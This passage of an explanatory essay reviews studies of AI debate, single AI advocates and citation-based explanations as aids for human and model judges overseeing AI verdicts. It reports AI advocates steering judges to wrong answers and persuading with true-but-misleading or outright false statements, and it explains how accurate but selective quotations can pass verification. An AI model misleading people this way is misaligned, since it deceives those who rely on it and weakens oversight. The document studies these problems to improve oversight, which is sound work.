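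The researchers then made the models more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This time the judges were other language models. They chose the right answer more often when debaters were more persuasive, but greater persuasiveness in a single advocate led them to the wrong answer more often. The software checked quotations in both cases, which could stop an advocate from passing off invented words as verified, but not from using genuine quotations more effectively.

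Newer experiments also favor debate over a single advocate, which is all that most products offer, but the gains are smaller. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. Human judges chose the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it. A single advocate made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Since guessing would give 50%, the debate mostly helped people who had started out with a false belief, and it left many of them wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while single advocates lowered it slightly.

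### How an accurate quotation can mislead

One claim in the experiment by Warren and colleagues was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without ever generating as much energy as it took to build. The claim came from a meme that misrepresented a professor. The original passage says that a badly placed windmill may never pay back its energy, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. Someone could support the meme with an accurate quotation by quoting only the part about badly placed windmills.

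A tool that verifies quotations would pass one that misleads by omission, because every word is in the source. To find the problem, a reader needs the rest of the passage, or an opponent who has read it and wants to quote the omitted part.

People are bad at noticing what is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people could spot flaws that researchers had put into an AI's written reasoning. When the flaw was an omission, people missed it and still relied heavily on the AI in 27.5% of trials, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented content. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI systems trying to persuade people made true but misleading statements in 37% of conversations and outright false ones in 51%. Judges who labelled the transcripts agreed less about misleading statements than about any other category.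 Automated judges don't easily solve this, because language models that can return a separate verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence do so too rarely, according to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026).

Requiring a system to name the true cause of its decision would not prevent selective quotation either. Suppose a model accepts the windmill claim because it relied only on the half-sentence about bad sites. Quoting that half-sentence would accurately report the cause of the decision but still mislead the reader.

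### What nobody told the raters

None of these experiments tested what happens when people learn whether the evidence in front of them caused the AI's verdict. In the DeepMind study, the verdict was the majority of about 33 runs, each with its own searches. The researchers took the quotations on the screen from one of those runs, chosen because another model, trained on people's preferences, scored its output highest. Removing that run's evidence would rarely have changed the majority verdict. Irons and colleagues selected paragraphs by searching for the words of the finished answer, so their choice did not depend on which paragraphs the model had used.

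Warren and colleagues came closest to an exception. Their explanations opened by telling participants which parts of the evidence had "the most impact" on the AI's verdict or certainty. But everyone who got an explanation read such a statement, and the experiment did not check whether the statements were true or compare true ones with false ones. To explain the verdict, the researchers asked the model to justify it by referring to the passages, which can produce a plausible but unfaithful explanation. They based the explanations of certainty on a method that first searches inside the model for pairs of phrases that influence it.

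Sun (2026), one of the researchers, included the experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Sun acknowledges that the thesis used separate studies to test whether explanations were faithful to the model and whether they were useful to people, and recommends testing the same explanations for both.

Data analysis offers another near-exception. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes citations that link a chatbot's statement about a dataset to the steps of the analysis behind it. People rated wrong statements as less accurate when they had these citations than when they had the program code or no explanation. They also rated correct statements as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. These steps are much closer to a cause of the statement than a web page found afterwards,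 but the experiment did not compare them with relevant-looking steps that had played no part in producing it.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could collect a few hundred AI decisions, some of them wrong, and find the decisive document in each by removing documents to see which one changes the decision. All raters would see the same documents, but one group would get a correct label for the decisive document, another a false label, and a third no label. The labels could also come from a model trained to disclose what influenced it, like those of Zhou and colleagues, but raters would then also see the model's mistaken labels.

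Correctly labeling the decisive evidence might make little difference to fact-checkers, who need only a good source. It should matter more when an overseer reviews a decision about a person. In the homeowner's case, an employee who knew that the record of earlier claims was decisive could ask who owned the house when those claims were made.
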